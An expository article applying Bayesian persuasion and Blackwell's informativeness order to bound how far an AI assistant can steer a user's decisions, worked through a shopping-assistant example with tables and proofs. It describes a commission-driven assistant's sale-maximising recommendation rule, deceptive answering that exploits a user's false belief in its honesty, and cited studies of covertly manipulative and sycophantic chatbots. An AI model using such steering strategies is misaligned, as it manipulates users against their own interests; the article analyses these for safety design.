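# Bounding an AI assistant's influence on human decisions using informativeness orderings of signals

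## What is being bounded, and for whom

An AI assistant influences a decision when its replies change what a person believes or does. We can study that influence mathematically by treating each reply as a signal, something that is more likely to appear when the world is one way than when it is another. Three fields already have theorems about signals. Statisticians compare signals by how useful they are to someone facing a decision. Economists work out how much an interested party can influence a decision by choosing what the decision-maker learns. Computer security researchers bound how much an attacker can infer from data a system leaks.

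Some of these theorems imply upper limits on an assistant's influence. Such limits are attractive because they can hold even when nobody knows what objective the assistant learned in training. But "influence" has several meanings, and a theorem usually limits only one of them. Many limits also hold only for a user with particular beliefs and aims.

### A shopping assistant as a table of probabilities

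Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant about a product. Whether the product suits the user is the *state*, a fact that matters to the decision and that the user does not know. Before reading any reply, the user assigns a probability of 0.3 to the product being suitable. This probability is the *prior*.

The user can buy the product or not. Buying is worth 1 to the user if the product is suitable and −1 if it is unsuitable, and not buying is worth 0. A set of actions, with a payoff for each action in each state, is a *decision problem*. If the product is suitable with probability p, buying has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the user buys when p is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the user is indifferent and, by convention, buys. At 0.3 buying would lose 0.4 on average, so a user who hears nothing does not buy. The assistant's objective favours a sale in either state, perhaps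 because the shop that runs it earns a commission.

The numbers follow a courtroom example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor faces a judge who starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5.

Now suppose the assistant has a test of fit, say a comparison of the product with the user's past purchases. The test is right 75% of the time in either state, and the assistant passes on the result honestly. Its way of answering is then a small table:

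| State | Message: "It suits you" | Message: "It does not suit you" |
|---|---|---|
| Product suits | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Product does not suit | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Statisticians call such a table an *experiment*: a rule giving, for each state, the probability of each message. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, and its table would need a column for each, but the mathematics is the same. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) treats a model's answers as a map from states to distributions over messages. The table records only how the probability of each reply varies with the state. Even a well-argued recommendation carries no information about whether the product is suitable if it appears equally often either way.

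A user who knows the table can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely the product is to suit them after each message. This probability, called the *posterior*, is the prior times the probability of the message if the product suits them, divided by the overall probability of the message. "It suits you" appears with probability 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. The posterior after it is 0.225 / 0.4, or 0.5625, so the user buys. After "It does not suit you" the posterior is 0.075 / 0.6, or 0.125, so the user does not buy. A *Bayesian user* is one who knows how messages depend on states, updates by this rule and maximises expected payoff.

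*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (distributions with no outcome in common). With only two states, the distance between two beliefs is the difference between the probabilities they give to one of the states, so the favourable message moves the user's belief by 0.2625. The same measure applies to the rows of the table. "It suits you" has probability 0.75 in one row and 0.25 in the other, so the rows are 0.5 apart. A Bayesian user would learn nothing about the state if the rows were at distance 0, and would learn the state with certainty if they were at distance 1.

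### Four things that "influence" can mean

Influence can mean changing the user's beliefs, changing what the user does compared with hearing nothing, changing the user's own expected payoff, or *steering*, which is raising the probability that the user takes the action the assistant's objective favours.

These differ once the assistant can do something other than report its test. Suppose it knows for certain whether the product suits the user. It could tell the truth, or it could recommend the product every time it suits the user and three times in seven when it does not. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the second rule is optimal for a sender who only wants the sale (in their example, a conviction). A user who knows this rule and sees a recommendation has a posterior of exactly 0.5 that the product suits them, and buys.

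| Way of answering | Average movement of belief | Chance that the action changes | Change in user's expected payoff | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Honest report of the 75% test | 0.21 | 40% | +0.05 | 40% |
| Sale-maximising rule | 0.24 | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| The whole truth | 0.42 | 30% | +0.30 | 30% |

Telling the full truth moves beliefs most but leads to fewer sales than either the honest test or the sale-maximising rule. The sale-maximising rule moves beliefs only slightly more than the honest test but leads to 50% more sales. Half of those purchases are mistakes, so the user is no better off than under silence. A regulator who capped average belief movement at 0.3 would ban full honesty and permit the sale-maximising rule.

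In larger problems too, an AI can steer a user's decisions without improving the user's payoff. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a user who guesses a string of yes-or-no facts and an AI that tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. The shopping example is their case with a single fact. They prove that if the user's prior treats the facts as independent, an AI that steers optimally gets each "yes" as often as Bayes' rule permits, and the user does exactly as well as without the AI. When the facts are correlated, the user can gain something, but never more than half of the payoff available from the prior alone. The theorem limits the user's gain but not the steering, which is complete in the independent case, where the user gains nothing.

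In the table, the chance that the action changes equals the chance of a sale only because this user would not otherwise buy. If a user has a prior of 0.6 and would buy unprompted, the honest test leads them not to buy 45% of the time, so the assistant often changes the action while sales fall. Capping how often the action changes also caps steering, because the chance of a sale cannot rise by more than the chance that the action changes. However, a cap on steering does not limit how often the action changes.

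Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines an adviser's power as the total variation distance between what happens with the advice and what would have happened without it. If a person follows the advice on a fraction ε of occasions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway, the distance at any single step is at most ε. Oberman also points out a gap in checks of this kind. A message can recommend exactly what the person was going to do, and so leave that action unchanged, while making the person more inclined to follow the next message.

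Experimenters have found similar separations when measuring these quantities in people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recorded beliefs and behaviour separately for 10,101 participants. Most participants talked with a model that had a covert goal, and the rest read static cards. In the health task, about food supplements, the experimental condition had a statistically significant effect on beliefs, but not on whether people would give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement or ask to consult an adviser.

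Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran something close to the shopping example. Participants chose an e-book to receive, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants picked one. With a chatbot under instructions to promote them, 61.2% did. Yet the share who kept their book when offered a dollar instead did not differ significantly between the conditions. So the steering was large, and this measure of what the choice was worth to the user barely registered it. (Willingness to keep a book is of course only a rough stand-in for the payoff in the theory.)

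This matters when borrowing theorems from statistics and security, because much of the mathematics in those fields concerns what the recipient of a signal can gain. The people who developed it had in mind either a scientist who wants to learn or an attacker who should be kept from learning. A user whose assistant is trying to sell them something is not quite in either position.

### Why the limit should not depend on the user

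The same table of message probabilities affects different people very differently. Keep the honest 75% test and vary the user:

| Prior | Buys when probability reaches | Chance of a sale without advice | Chance of a sale with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0% | 70% |

A designer who certified the assistant based on its effect on the user in the second row would be wrong about the user in the last row, a demanding buyer who already leans towards the product. A *user-independent bound* is a limit that depends only on the assistant's experiment and holds for every prior and every decision problem, including those not in the table.

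Some quantities do have this property. Under the honest test, no message is more than three times as likely in one state as in the other, and this limit depends only on the assistant's table. By Bayes' rule, a message can therefore multiply or divide any reader's odds that the product suits them by at most three. For the user at 0.3, odds of 3 to 7 become at most 9 to 7, which is the posterior of 0.5625 again.

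The designer wants such a bound mostly because an assistant on general release answers people whose beliefs and aims the designer never sees, and who may change both halfway through a conversation. An adversarial reason seems at least as strong. The assistant reads the conversation and may learn a good deal about the particular user, so under a guarantee that holds for the average user, it could still concentrate its influence on the exceptions.

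Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, is the model for this kind of demand. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, one experiment ranks above another when every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior and any loss function, weakly prefers it. The ranking depends on whether one experiment is a *garbling* of the other, meaning a version of it with noise added. This standard is so strict that many pairs of experiments have no ranking. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example from medical classification. The usefulness of a set of beliefs depends on how probable a disease must be before a doctor intervenes, so the better of two systems can become the worse when that threshold moves. The paper presents this as "the correct conclusion" and not a defect of the method, but it is still a drawback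 for someone trying to bound influence, because a limit that covers the most susceptible conceivable user will often be far above the actual influence on an ordinary one.

### The Alignment Project's questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has put these issues on a funded research agenda. Its Alignment Project is an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The agenda's section on economics, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, includes a list of problems in *information design*, the study of what information to give to people who will act on it. (Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, survey the field and treat Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model as one part of it.)

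AISI supposes that people know a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them, and asks whether those people can design mechanisms that make it optimal for the AI to send more information, "for example, by limiting the form the message has to take". It then asks how sensitive the persuasion model is to its assumptions, mentioning multiple dimensions and bounded rationality and errors. Getting more information from the AI is closer to raising the user's payoff than to limiting how far the AI can steer the user. It doesn't guarantee a higher payoff either, since the sale-maximising rule shows that an assistant can send a fair amount of information and leave the user no better off.

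UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first 60 grants in February 2026. One went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues, to apply mechanism design (the economics of rules and incentives) and information design to advanced AI. Their first paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), followed in September. It describes an AI by the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the state and an experiment, like those in the shopping table, that represents what it can find out. The designer knows none of these for certain. The AI in the paper acts directly rather than only advising, so the paper supplies no cap on advice, but it shows how to reason when the assistant's aims and knowledge are as uncertain as the user's.

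### Known states, a known rule and correct updating

Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field, notes that the effects of persuasion can arise "even when everyone is fully rational and understands the data-generating process". An assistant can therefore steer a user who isn't gullible. Real users may not meet those conditions, so an upper limit on influence that assumes them may not hold in practice.

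One assumption is that the user has a complete list of the relevant states and a probability for each. Real choices have many dimensions, and an assistant may raise a consideration that was not on the user's list. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a partial solution to the problem of specifying what the assistant could reveal. The state can be defined as the result of the most informative signal the sender can generate, so that every possible answer is a garbling of that signal. This specifies what the assistant can convey, but it does not establish that the user has considered those possibilities.

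The assumption that the user knows the answering rule looks more fragile. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender commits to an experiment and the receiver sees which one. They prove that a sender who cannot commit can do no better, so 60% remains a ceiling on sales across a wide class of communication games. But the receivers in those games still understand the sender's strategy. If the shopping user believes the assistant is honestly reporting a test that is 75% accurate, but it answers "It suits you" every time, its answers convey no information. The user still computes a posterior of 0.5625 and always buys. Sales rise to 100%, and the user loses 0.4 on average.

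Two papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, study mistakes of this type. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a Bayesian user goes wrong by assuming the AI's examples come from the true distribution when the AI has picked them to fit the user's hypothesis. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) compares a naive user, who assumes the chatbot is impartial, with an informed user, who knows it may be sycophantic and tries to infer how sycophantic it is.

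The remaining assumption is that users update correctly. Even a user who knows the assistant's rule has to apply Bayes' rule to it, and people often do not. Framing, such as the words a seller uses to introduce itself or its evidence, can also matter. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models framing and allows it to shift the receiver's beliefs in ways that need not follow Bayes' rule. Two assistants with identical probability tables could then sell at different rates, and no theorem based only on the tables would account for the difference.

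## The Blackwell order: when one source of information is better for everyone

Extra information never lowers a Bayesian user's expected payoff, because the user can ignore it. Deciding which of two sources contains more information is harder. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as informative as another if the second is a noisy version, or garbling, of the first.

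### Noise that does not depend on the state

Suppose the assistant knows for certain whether the product suits the user but flips its answer at random a quarter of the time. Its table is then the same as the 75% test's, so the test is a garbling of the whole truth.

In matrix notation, let Q be the table of the original experiment, with a row for each state and a column for each message. Let M be the noise, with a row for each original message and a column for each new one. The table of the garbled experiment is then P = QM. The entries of M are non-negative, and each of its rows sums to 1. M must also be the same for every state, as *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) emphasises.

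The noise can depend on the original message, though, so the sale-maximising rule is also a garbling of the whole truth. It always turns "suitable" into a recommendation, and it does the same to "unsuitable" three times in seven.

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which the 75% test is run twice, with independent errors. The four possible pairs of results have probabilities 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 if the product suits, and the same numbers in reverse order if it does not. Discarding the second result leaves the single test, so one run is a garbling of two.

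We measure the value of these experiments using a payoff of 1 for a correct choice (buying a suitable product or declining an unsuitable one) and 0 for a mistake. These payoffs lead to the same decisions and the same gains from advice as the ones used so far. The table also includes a second user, who starts out 70% confident that the product is suitable.

| What the user learns | Expected payoff, prior 0.3 | Expected payoff, prior 0.7 |
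|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One run of the 75% test | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two runs of the 75% test | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| The whole truth | 1 | 1 |
| Sale-maximising rule | 0.70 | 0.87 |

In the first four rows, each experiment is a garbling of the one below it, and the payoff rises from each row to the next for both users. A more informative experiment can also leave the payoff unchanged. A user with a prior of 0.5 gets 0.75 from one run and 0.75 from two, because a second result that contradicts the first only brings the user back to 0.5.

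The sale-maximising rule doesn't fit into the sequence. It is worthless to the user it was designed to exploit, but the more optimistic user would prefer it to two honest tests. The rule recommends every suitable product, so a product it doesn't recommend must be unsuitable, which is valuable to know for someone who was about to buy it.

### Blackwell's theorem and its proof

Take two experiments with tables Q and P. By Blackwell's theorem, these statements are equivalent:

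- P is a garbling of Q.
- Every Bayesian user, with any prior, does at least as well with Q as with P in every decision problem.
- Every state-by-state pattern of actions that a user can achieve with P is also achievable with Q.

A pattern of actions gives the probability of each action in each state. For the shopping user, it is the chance x of buying if the product suits and the chance y of buying if it doesn't. A user who hears nothing can only achieve pairs (x, y) with x = y, while one who hears the truth can achieve any pair. With the 75% test, the possible pairs fill a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0) for never buying, (0.75, 0.25) for following the test, (1, 1) for always buying and (0.25, 0.75) for doing the opposite of the test.

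One direction of the proof is easy. Suppose P = QM and the user receives a message from Q. The user can apply the noise M privately, say by rolling dice, and then do whatever a user of P would have done with the result. Each action then has the same probability in each state as under P, so the expected payoff is the same. Responding optimally to the original message does at least as well. In symbols, if A is a strategy for P (a table of action probabilities after each message), then PA = (QM)A = Q(MA), and MA is a strategy for Q.

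The converse is harder because the proof has to construct a noise rule using only facts about users' preferences. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* proves it with a separation argument. The set of patterns achievable with Q is convex, because a user can randomise between two strategies, and it is closed and bounded. If some pattern achievable with P lies outside this set, then there are weights, one for each action in each state, that give the pattern a strictly higher weighted sum of probabilities than any pattern achievable with Q. A user who has these weights as payoffs and considers all states equally likely does strictly better with P than with Q. So if every user weakly prefers Q, then every pattern achievable with P is also achievable with Q.

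To get the noise rule, let the available actions be "repeat message 1", "repeat message 2" and so on. A user of P can repeat what they read, so their pattern of actions is the table P. A user of Q must be able to produce the same pattern, and the strategy that does this is the noise rule M.

The 75% test (Q) and the sale-maximising rule (P) illustrate the construction. Every pattern the test can produce satisfies 3x − y ≤ 2. A user who follows the sale-maximising rule has x = 1 and y = 3/7, so 3x − y is about 2.57. The weights 3 and −1 describe a user who gains 3 from buying a suitable product and loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one. If this user thinks the two states equally likely, the honest 75% test yields an expected payoff of 1, the same as buying without advice, because refusing is no better than buying even after an unfavourable result. The sale-maximising rule yields about 1.29.

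The textbook also proves a version of the theorem about posteriors. P is a garbling of Q exactly when, for every prior, every continuous convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under Q as under P. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Each posterior under the garbled experiment is an average of posteriors under the original, so garbling pulls the posteriors together and cannot raise the average of a convex function. The payoff from the best action is convex because each action's expected payoff is a straight-line function of the posterior, and the best payoff is the highest of these lines. In the running example it is the larger of p and 1 − p.

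### Testing for a garbling

For two finite tables, linear-programming software can either find a suitable M or establish that none exists, because the conditions that QM equals P, that the entries of M are non-negative and that its rows sum to 1 are all linear in those entries.

In many pairs of information sources, neither is better for everyone. Suppose test A finds proof of suitability for half of the products that suit the user, and test B finds proof of unsuitability for half of those that don't. Neither test ever produces a false proof.

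| State | A: proof that it suits | A: no result | B: proof that it does not suit | B: no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product suits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product does not suit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To imitate A using B, someone would have to report "proof that it suits" with some probability k after B's proof and some probability l after no result. A never gives this result for an unsuitable product, so 0.5k + 0.5l = 0, which means k and l are both 0. But A gives it for half of suitable products, which requires l = 0.5. No noise rule satisfies both conditions, so B cannot imitate A. The same argument with the states exchanged shows that A cannot imitate B.

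The theorem then guarantees that users disagree about which test is better. For the user with a prior of 0.3 who earns 1 for a correct choice, A raises the expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.85, while B adds nothing because this user would not buy after either of its messages. At a prior of 0.7, B gives the same increase and A adds nothing. Users with the same prior can also disagree if their payoffs differ. A user with a prior of 0.3 who gains 4 from buying a suitable product and loses 1 from buying an unsuitable one would buy without advice, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A raises that to 0.60 and B to 0.85.

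Another way to compare tables is by the *likelihood ratio* of each message, here its probability if the product suits divided by its probability if it doesn't. A garbled message is a mixture of original messages, so its ratio lies between the lowest and highest original ratios. When the original experiment has only two messages, the converse also holds, and any experiment whose ratios all lie in that range is a garbling of it. The ratios are 3 and 1/3 for the 75% test, and 7/3 and 0 for the sale-maximising rule. The 75% test's range excludes 0 and the sale-maximising rule's range excludes 3, so neither is a garbling of the other.

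Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, proved a general form of this criterion for an original experiment with as many messages as states. With three states, each message has two likelihood ratios, both measured against the same reference state, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. If the three original messages form a triangle, another experiment is a garbling of the original exactly when all its messages fall inside the triangle.

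When the original experiment has more messages than there are states, the range of likelihood ratios isn't enough to show whether another experiment is a garbling of it, because it also matters how often each message appears. For example, a test that reveals the truth 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has the most extreme likelihood ratios possible. But it raises the payoff of the user at 0.3 only to 0.703, so the 75% test cannot be a garbling of it.

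For two states, there is a complete test that takes frequency into account. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) uses it in its proofs. The test starts from a prior of 0.5 and measures how far the posterior falls below a given threshold on average, counting zero when it doesn't. The better experiment must have at least as large an average shortfall at every threshold. This amounts to checking yes-or-no decisions for every possible buyer, from the most eager to the most demanding. No similarly simple family of test decisions is known for three or more states.

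All these methods need the tables, which nobody has for a language model that can produce any text. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* lists a related practical problem as open: testing whether one language model's internal representations are a garbling of another's.

### Many independent signals

Two experiments that Blackwell's order does not rank may become comparable when the user sees many independent results from each. Blackwell raised this possibility in 1951, and several researchers later found examples. In Azrieli's example, test C reveals the truth half the time and is otherwise blank, while test D always gives an answer and is right 90% of the time.

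After a single run, a user with a prior of 0.5 who is paid for correct choices prefers D, which yields 0.90, compared with 0.75 for C. But a user with the same prior who won't buy without 95% certainty can use only C. After eleven runs, even the first user prefers C. All eleven runs of C are blank once in 2,048 cases, and the user then has to guess, so a user relying on C is wrong about 0.024% of the time. A user who follows the majority of eleven results from D is wrong about 0.030% of the time.

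Mu and colleagues found the general rule for two states. They use *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different two probability distributions are. For distributions μ and ν and a positive number t other than 1, the divergence is 1/(t − 1) times the logarithm of the sum, over all messages m, of μ(m)^t × ν(m)^(1 − t). At t = 1 it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As t grows, it approaches the logarithm of the highest likelihood ratio, so for large t it depends mostly on the most revealing messages.

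Say that one experiment dominates another in large samples if, for every sufficiently large n, the Blackwell order places n independent runs of the first above n runs of the second. Mu and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the first has higher Rényi divergences for every t, whichever of the two states is taken as the true one. The theorem requires bounded likelihood ratios, and the two experiments must differ in both their highest and their lowest ratio. (An extension allows the dominating experiment to have unbounded ratios, as C does.)

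Showing that the condition is necessary is fairly easy. Each divergence ranks experiments in the same way as expected payoff does in some decision problem, and n independent runs multiply the divergence by n. An experiment that is worse than another at some t therefore stays worse at that t when the user runs both n times, for any n. Proving sufficiency required estimating the probabilities of very unusual sequences of results.

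They also give a sample size that is always enough, though they describe it as far from tight. Below that size, adding runs can undo dominance. They report a pair of experiments for which two runs of one dominate two runs of the other, but three runs do not dominate three. They also show that, under the same conditions on divergences, adding some independent source of information makes the two experiments comparable after one run each. Whether one assistant is better than another for everyone can therefore depend on what other information its users have.

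For three or more states, Mu and colleagues derived a similar list of inequalities that large-sample dominance requires. They conjectured that the list was also sufficient. In September 2026 Liu disproved this with three states and two messages:

| State | Experiment P: message 1 | Experiment P: message 2 | Experiment Q: message 1 | Experiment Q: message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
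| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

P satisfies every inequality on the list relative to Q, but n runs of P do not dominate n runs of Q for any n.

To prove this, we plot each sequence of n messages as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities in state 1 and state 2, each divided by its probability in state 0. For every sequence from P, the product of the coordinates is (16/25)^n, so all of P's points lie on a single hyperbola. The sequence from Q that consists entirely of message 2 lies on the same hyperbola. If n runs of Q were a garbling of n runs of P, this point would be a weighted average of P's points. But an average of different points on the hyperbola lies strictly above it, so Q's point would have to be one of P's points. That would make a power of 4 equal to a power of 9, which is impossible for positive n.

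Liu's theorem rules out this list of inequalities, though another list might work. The simple large-sample criterion currently applies only to questions with two possible answers.

### What the order gives a designer

Suppose a designer can describe everything the assistant can find out about the state as one experiment, the *ceiling experiment*. Anything the assistant computes from the result, without further access to the state, is a garbling of that experiment. By the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, the assistant's replies are then worth no more to any Bayesian user than the ceiling experiment itself. If the assistant has only the result of one 75% test, no reply can give the user with prior 0.3 an expected payoff above 0.75. The designer can be sure of this without knowing the assistant's objective or its answering rule.

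Asking the same assistant ten times does not raise the cap, because all ten replies come from one test result, whereas the large-sample theorems concern repeated tests with independent errors. A web search in the middle of the conversation does raise the cap, because it gives the assistant new information about the state.

The designer has to describe what the assistant knows, not just how likely each reply is in each state. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* points out that a garbling relation between two tables does not determine how the signals themselves are related. Suppose the user holds a secret random bit. The assistant knows both the bit and the truth, and it flips its answer whenever the bit is 1. Each reply is equally likely in both states, so the replies' table is as uninformative as silence, but a user who knows the bit can recover the truth. For the user at 0.3, a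 cap based on the table of replies would be 0.70, while the correct cap, based on the assistant's knowledge, is 1.

For any pair of experiments, Le Cam's *deficiency* measures how far the first falls short of the second, which Blackwell's order does not. *Transitional Conditional Independence* describes it as the quantitative counterpart of that order. One way to define it is to garble the first experiment so that it resembles the second as closely as possible, then take the total variation distance between their rows in the state where that distance is largest. The deficiency of silence relative to the 75% test is 0.25.

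The Blackwell order also does not limit how often the user's action changes. By the convex-function version of the theorem, a garbling cannot increase the user's expected payoff or the average movement of the user's belief, since distance from the prior is a convex function of the posterior. But a garbling can increase the chance of a sale, which is not a convex function of the posterior because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the buying threshold.

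This is how the 75% test and the sale-maximising rule can both change the action of the user at 0.3 more often than the whole truth does, although both are garblings of it. The order limits how closely purchases can track suitability. With the 75% test, for example, the chance of buying a suitable product can exceed the chance of buying an unsuitable one by at most 0.5. But the order does not limit how often the user buys, since even a user with no information can always buy. A limit on steering therefore has to cover every garbling of the ceiling experiment, including those that give the user much less information than the assistant has.

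## How far a strategic assistant can steer a Bayesian user

The sale-maximising rule solves one case of a general problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow posed. A sender commits to an experiment that the receiver can see, and the sender cannot alter or hide the message the experiment produces. In the shopping example, the assistant is the sender and knows whether the product suits the user, who is the receiver.

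### Beliefs must average to the prior

Bayes' rule puts one restriction on how the assistant can change the user's beliefs, which is that the posterior, averaged over all messages, must equal the prior. Under the honest 75% test, for example, the user reaches 0.5625 in 40% of cases and 0.125 in the other 60%, which averages to the prior of 0.3. The assistant cannot make the user more optimistic after one message without making them more pessimistic after another.

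Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction. Choose any posteriors, and any frequencies for them, that average to the prior. An experiment that produces them always exists. In each state, it sends a message with probability

(posterior probability of the state × overall frequency of the message) / prior probability of the state.

We can therefore look first for the distribution of user beliefs that is best for the assistant, then work out the answering rule that produces it. They also proved that the sender loses nothing by only sending recommendations of actions. If several messages would each lead the user to buy, the assistant can merge them into one, and the user will still buy. A decision between buying and not buying therefore needs only two messages, however many texts a language model can write.

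### The concave envelope

Let v(p) be the chance of a sale when the user assigns probability p to the product being suitable. In the example, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 at 0.5 or above. If the assistant stays silent, the chance of a sale is v(0.3) = 0.

An assistant that induces two different posteriors gets a weighted average of v at those two beliefs, with weights that make the beliefs average to 0.3. On a graph of v, this average is the height at p = 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points, and the assistant does best with the line that is highest there. The best results for all priors together form the *concave envelope* of v, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and is flat after that, so the assistant's best result at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

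The optimal beliefs are at the ends of the line, 0 and 0.5. For these to average to 0.3, the user must reach a belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases. By the formula above, the assistant then recommends a suitable product with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 and an unsuitable one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

Half of the purchases are mistakes, so the user's accuracy stays at 0.70.

This happens because the assistant recommends as many products as it can without losing the sale. If the user strictly preferred to buy after a recommendation, the assistant could recommend a few more unsuitable products and the user would still buy. If some of the products it advised against were suitable, it could recommend those too. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them. This honesty makes his recommendation credible to everyone else, and the seller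 ends up with all the consumer surplus.

The answer also depends slightly on the assumption that the user buys when exactly indifferent. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, show that a sender can adjust the rule slightly so that the receiver strictly prefers the action the sender favours. Raising the posterior after a recommendation to 0.51 only lowers sales from 60% to 58.8%.

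The assistant does best by saying nothing if v is concave and by revealing everything if v is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a politician who wants policy to match the state and a lobbyist who wants it at α × state + (1 − α) × a fixed target. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if α is below 1/2, however far away the target is. So an assistant whose preferred outcome is far from the user's may still do best by telling the whole truth, provided that outcome changes enough with the facts.

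### Less information, more sales

Suppose the assistant recommends every suitable product and a share r of the unsuitable ones. For the user with prior 0.3:

| Share r of unsuitable products recommended | Posterior after a recommendation | Chance of a sale | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the whole truth) | 1 | 30% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 44% | 0.86 |
| 3/7 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0% | 0.70 |
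| 1 (same as silence) | 0.3 | 0% | 0.70 |

Each rule is a garbling of the one above it, since the assistant can get from one to the next by turning some negative answers into recommendations. Accuracy never rises down the table, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but sales double and then fall sharply.

Forcing an assistant to be more informative can therefore reduce steering. In this example, moving from the sale-maximising rule to telling the whole truth halves sales. A designer who makes an assistant's answers noisier, perhaps to protect privacy or hide trade secrets, may increase its influence on purchases.

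The most an assistant can achieve by choosing its rule never falls when it knows more, that is, when its ceiling experiment improves, because it can always discard the extra information. Limits on what the assistant knows can therefore limit steering, even though limits on the informativeness of its replies may not.

### Prior divided by threshold

The 60% figure is an instance of a limit that holds for any event, any number of states and any experiment. Suppose the user acts when their probability for the event reaches a threshold t, and let q be the chance that this happens. Messages that bring the user to t or above contribute at least q × t to the average posterior, and the remaining messages cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average is the prior, q × t is at most the prior, and so

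q ≤ prior / t.

This limit is an instance of Markov's inequality. It also applies to a long conversation in which the user may buy at any point, because the user's beliefs, recorded at the moment of purchase or at the end if there is no purchase, still average to the prior. An assistant therefore cannot exceed the limit by talking until the user gives in, as long as the user understands that it is doing this.

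An assistant that knows the truth can reach the limit by recommending the action whenever the event is true and, when it is false, with probability prior × (1 − t) / (t × (1 − prior)). *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) gives an example with a prior of 1/2, where the receiver loses 3 by adopting a bad product and gains 1 by adopting a good one. The threshold t is then 3/4, and the sender can get the receiver to adopt the product two-thirds of the time.

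This limit is simple and exact, but it depends heavily on the user:

| Prior | Buys when probability reaches | Chance of a sale without advice | Highest possible chance with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.499 | 0.5 | 0% | 99.8% |

As the prior approaches the threshold from below, the assistant can raise the chance of a sale from 0 to as close to 1 as we like. The worst case over all users is therefore 1, the same as with no limit.

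Steering the user in the last row also takes almost no information. The assistant recommends every suitable product and 99.6% of unsuitable ones, so the two rows of its table are only 0.004 apart in total variation distance. This user was already nearly indifferent, and would expect to lose only 0.002 by buying without any advice. The Bayesian users who are easiest to steer therefore have the least at stake, by their own beliefs. That is somewhat reassuring for a single purchase, but less so when an assistant talks to millions of people who are close to indifferent about the same thing, such as which of two similar products to buy.

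### A cap on the user's benefit

Yachbes and Tardos study a guessing game that is a larger version of the shopping problem. The user guesses the answers to n yes-or-no facts and earns 1 point for each correct guess. The AI knows all the answers and earns 1 point each time the user guesses "yes", right or wrong. R₀ is the number of correct guesses the user would expect from the prior alone.

Under any rule that is optimal for the AI, the user's expected number of correct guesses out of n has an exact upper bound of (n + R₀)/2, where R₀ is the number expected from guessing with the prior alone. Guessing from the prior gets at least half right in expectation, so this bound is never more than 3/2 of R₀.

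The proof bounds the sum of the user's and the AI's payoffs. If a fact is true, a "yes" gives 1 to both. If it is false, a "yes" gives 1 only to the AI and a "no" gives 1 only to the user. The sum therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of true facts, so a higher payoff for the AI lowers the maximum the user can get.

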